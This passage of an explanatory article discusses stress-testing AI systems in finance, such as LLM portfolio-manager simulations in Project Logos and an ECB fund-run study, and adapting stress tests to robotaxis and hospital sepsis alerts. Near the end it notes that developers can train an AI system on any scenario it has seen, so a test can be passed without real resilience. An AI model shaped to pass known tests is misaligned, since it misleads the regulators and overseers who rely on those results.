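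Much of the Bank's other work on AI concerns a fall in the value of AI companies or the damage that AI might do to other businesses. The private-markets exercise, for example, includes a scenario in which AI valuations drop and AI development slows. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI turmoil is one option for the next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had made no decision by October. A bank could pass such a test without learning how its own AI systems behave in a crash.

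The herding work includes Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions, and study how each kind interprets information, allocates its money and responds to constraints. They want to find what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike, whether similar decisions amplify losses under stress, and which interventions help.

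The comparison with rule-based managers is a strength, because simple rules can also make many investors sell together. Without it, we could learn little about AI from a crash in the simulation. However, the announced design doesn't include human managers, whom the agents would most often replace.

BIS plans to publish the software design, the experimental framework and its observations. By late November it had announced no findings, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described the project as under way. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* describes only simulations in progress, although its headline claims that the Bank had already simulated an AI-driven market collapse. According to the article, researchers are considering changing the agents' objectives to take account of public policy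 goals.

The closest published results are in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which the European Central Bank published in May. The economists simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. As in a bank run, leaving early can pay off if others are leaving. They compared language models with Q-learning agents, which start with no knowledge and learn from rewards over repeated trials.

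The Q-learning agents coordinated well, so nearly all of them stayed or nearly all of them left, but they sometimes ran on a healthy fund. This is plausibly because an agent that has learned to leave no longer finds out what staying would have earned. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, the language models did not run needlessly, but they had different expectations of what the others would do, which led to partial withdrawals that were harder to predict.

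These results suggest that a stress test using one kind of AI may miss the danger from another. They are consistent with results from the laboratory trading game, in which language models herded less than people had. But both experiments are simple, and language models that reason independently in a game may still all sell when a lender demands repayment.

If herding does prove dangerous, officials could stop trading across the market. In a June speech reported in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of circuit breakers and kill switches. Members of the Bank's AI consortium had already worried that a kill switch might also stop something essential, such as payments between banks. Regulators would therefore need to test the switch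 as well as the agents.

Few firms give their agents much freedom. A joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October 2026, found that of the 105 firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, gave agents broad autonomy. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, argues that testing and credible ways to intervene should come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. That order is still possible if adoption stays slow, but the Bank's committee warned in March that adoption could accelerate significantly.

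### Using the tools outside finance

Other industries use similar tests. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, European regulators ran stress tests on nuclear plants. Engineers raised the assumed severity of earthquakes, floods and power losses until they found the "cliff edge", the point at which a slightly worse event would cause a much worse outcome. Experts from other countries then reviewed the results. Plants added equipment such as mobile generators, which help whatever the cause of a power loss.

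Stress tests of electricity grids have fallen short because their scenarios were too mild. Before the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator compared its supplies with an extreme demand of about 67,000 MW, based on the cold winter of 2011. During Winter Storm Uri, demand would have reached almost 77,000 MW without the blackouts, and far more power plants failed than the scenario assumed. US regulators have since ordered a planning standard that requires grid companies to test their networks against extreme heat and cold and to prepare corrective plans if the networks fail.

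ECMWF already uses challenger models in weather forecasting by running AI and physics-based forecasts side by side. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices file a plan for future updates, including the tests that each update must pass. Such a plan helps in a crisis, when pressure to retrain quickly can lead to a worse model.

Adapting a bank's stress test to another industry requires deciding who writes the scenario, what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. The table gives one possible set of answers for two systems that struggled in past crises.

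| Decision | Bank | Robotaxi fleet | Hospital sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenario | Central bank | Regulator and city emergency services | Hospital safety board with outside doctors |
| Example scenario | Deep recession | Every traffic light in the city fails | Half the patients have a new disease and a quarter of nurses are ill |
| What a pass means | Capital stays above the minimum | Remote staff answer within two minutes | Nurses can respond to every alert, and patients do at least as well as under the older rules |
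| What follows a failure | More capital, or smaller dividends | A smaller fleet until the company fixes the problem | A higher alert threshold or a return to the older rules |

The last column shows why passing is harder to define outside finance. A bank's losses all reduce one number, its capital. A hospital would have to weigh missed sepsis cases against exhausted nurses, and a robotaxi company would have to weigh crashes against blocked ambulances. A company that sets its own scenario and pass mark can choose ones it already meets.

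Reverse tests need fewer of these decisions. In the invented queue of robotaxi requests, staff can answer 20 a minute and cars normally send 16. Managers could ask how many requests a minute would push the wait for an answer to ten minutes within a quarter of an hour. It would take about 33, only about twice the normal rate. They could then list events that might double the number of requests, such as a blackout, a flood or a crowd after fireworks, without estimating how likely each one is.

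Hospitals can also use back-testing, but they can't wait for patient outcomes as a bank waits for the end of the trading day. They could monitor how often the model issues alerts instead. If the 24 US hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had set a limit in advance of 14% on the share of patients with a sepsis alert, it would have prompted a review about two weeks after the first Covid case, at least a week before the University of Michigan paused its alerts. Exceeding the limit would not show whether the model was wrong, but it would alert people who could investigate.

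### What the tests have missed

Stress tests are often criticized for preparing for the last crisis. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. It was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's test, but the main 2022 scenario would have helped little because it assumed that short-term rates would stay near zero. Scenarios based on past crises are useful when a similar crisis recurs. In 2022 a sudden rise in UK government bond yields forced sales of bonds held in pension funds' borrowing-based strategies. Regulators then required larger reserves for such a shock, and the Bank of England reported that the strategies remained resilient when yields jumped in March 2026. That rise was slower than the one in 2022, so the larger reserves have not yet been tested by a shock as fast.

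Institutions also learn to pass stress tests. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the US mortgage market, were still passing their regulator's test in mid-2008, weeks before the government took control of them. The test's rules were public, and its main assumptions had not been updated for years. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

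Regulators could keep their models and scenarios secret, as the Federal Reserve largely did until it proposed in October 2025 to publish them for comment. Secrecy makes a test harder to game and could keep every bank from copying the regulator's model and its errors, but it also stops outsiders from finding those errors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and change the scenarios each year without notice. Changing the scenarios matters even more for AI, because developers can train a system on any scenario they have seen.

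The hardest objection is that validation has failed before. US regulators issued guidance on validating models in 2000, but banks with whole validation departments still held mortgage securities modelled on data that included no nationwide fall in house prices. Defenders reply that validators then often had too little influence to stop a profitable business, which is why the 2011 guidance centred on effective challenge. They also point out that banks came through 2020 with enough capital to keep lending. But governments and central banks supported borrowers and markets on an enormous scale that year, so the episode doesn't show how well the models or their validators would have done without that help.
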